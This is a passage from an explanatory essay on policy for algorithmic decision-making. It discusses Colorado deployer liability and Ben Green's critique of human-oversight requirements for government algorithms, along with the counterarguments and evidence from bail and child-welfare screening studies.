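A person's presence alone doesn't satisfy any of these tests, at least on paper. The tests differ in what a deployer has to prove. In Colorado, the letting company would be responsible for the threshold of 640 even though its vendor chose it. The company could point out that the vendor gave no notice. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) notes that the statute also has rules for dividing fault between the two if a rejected applicant sues for discrimination. But that would come after the refusals, so the company still has reason to check the setting itself.

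### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that such rules can make things worse. Of the 41 policies he examined, some banned decisions made solely by machines, some stressed that officials could override the machine, and others required human input to be "meaningful". All of them relied on people to catch an algorithm's errors, but the research Green reviewed suggests that people mostly can't. He concluded that ineffective oversight still reassures the public, so governments can adopt tools they otherwise could not justify. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the official who clicked "accept" instead of the people who chose the tool.

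Green proposed that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Other researchers accept much of the evidence but think institutions can make oversight work. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, argues that organisations should expect overseers to fail and build checks around them, as democracies do with officials. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, say an effective overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. A reviewer with 12 seconds and a preselected refusal lacks at least access to the relevant facts, which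 a deployer can provide.

The evidence on overrides doesn't settle the dispute. Most judges in the bail study made worse decisions than the algorithm, which supports Green, but call workers in Allegheny County caught many of the faulty scores from the county's screening tool. Human review can also be worthwhile even when it doesn't improve average accuracy, because it gives people someone to tell when the record is wrong. Green could accept both points and still ask for proof that a particular arrangement works before a government relies on it. A simulation with planted errors would be a reasonable way to provide that proof.

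Green's proposal is weaker on what happens after approval. An agency that passed his review could later lose a third of its reviewers or accept a new default, and the evidence that had justified its oversight would no longer match the agency's actual arrangement. The proposal also depends on an agency adopting a tool at a definite moment, whereas city employees bought AI on purchasing cards or received it in updates to software they already had. It was written for governments, and a private landlord would face no public vote.
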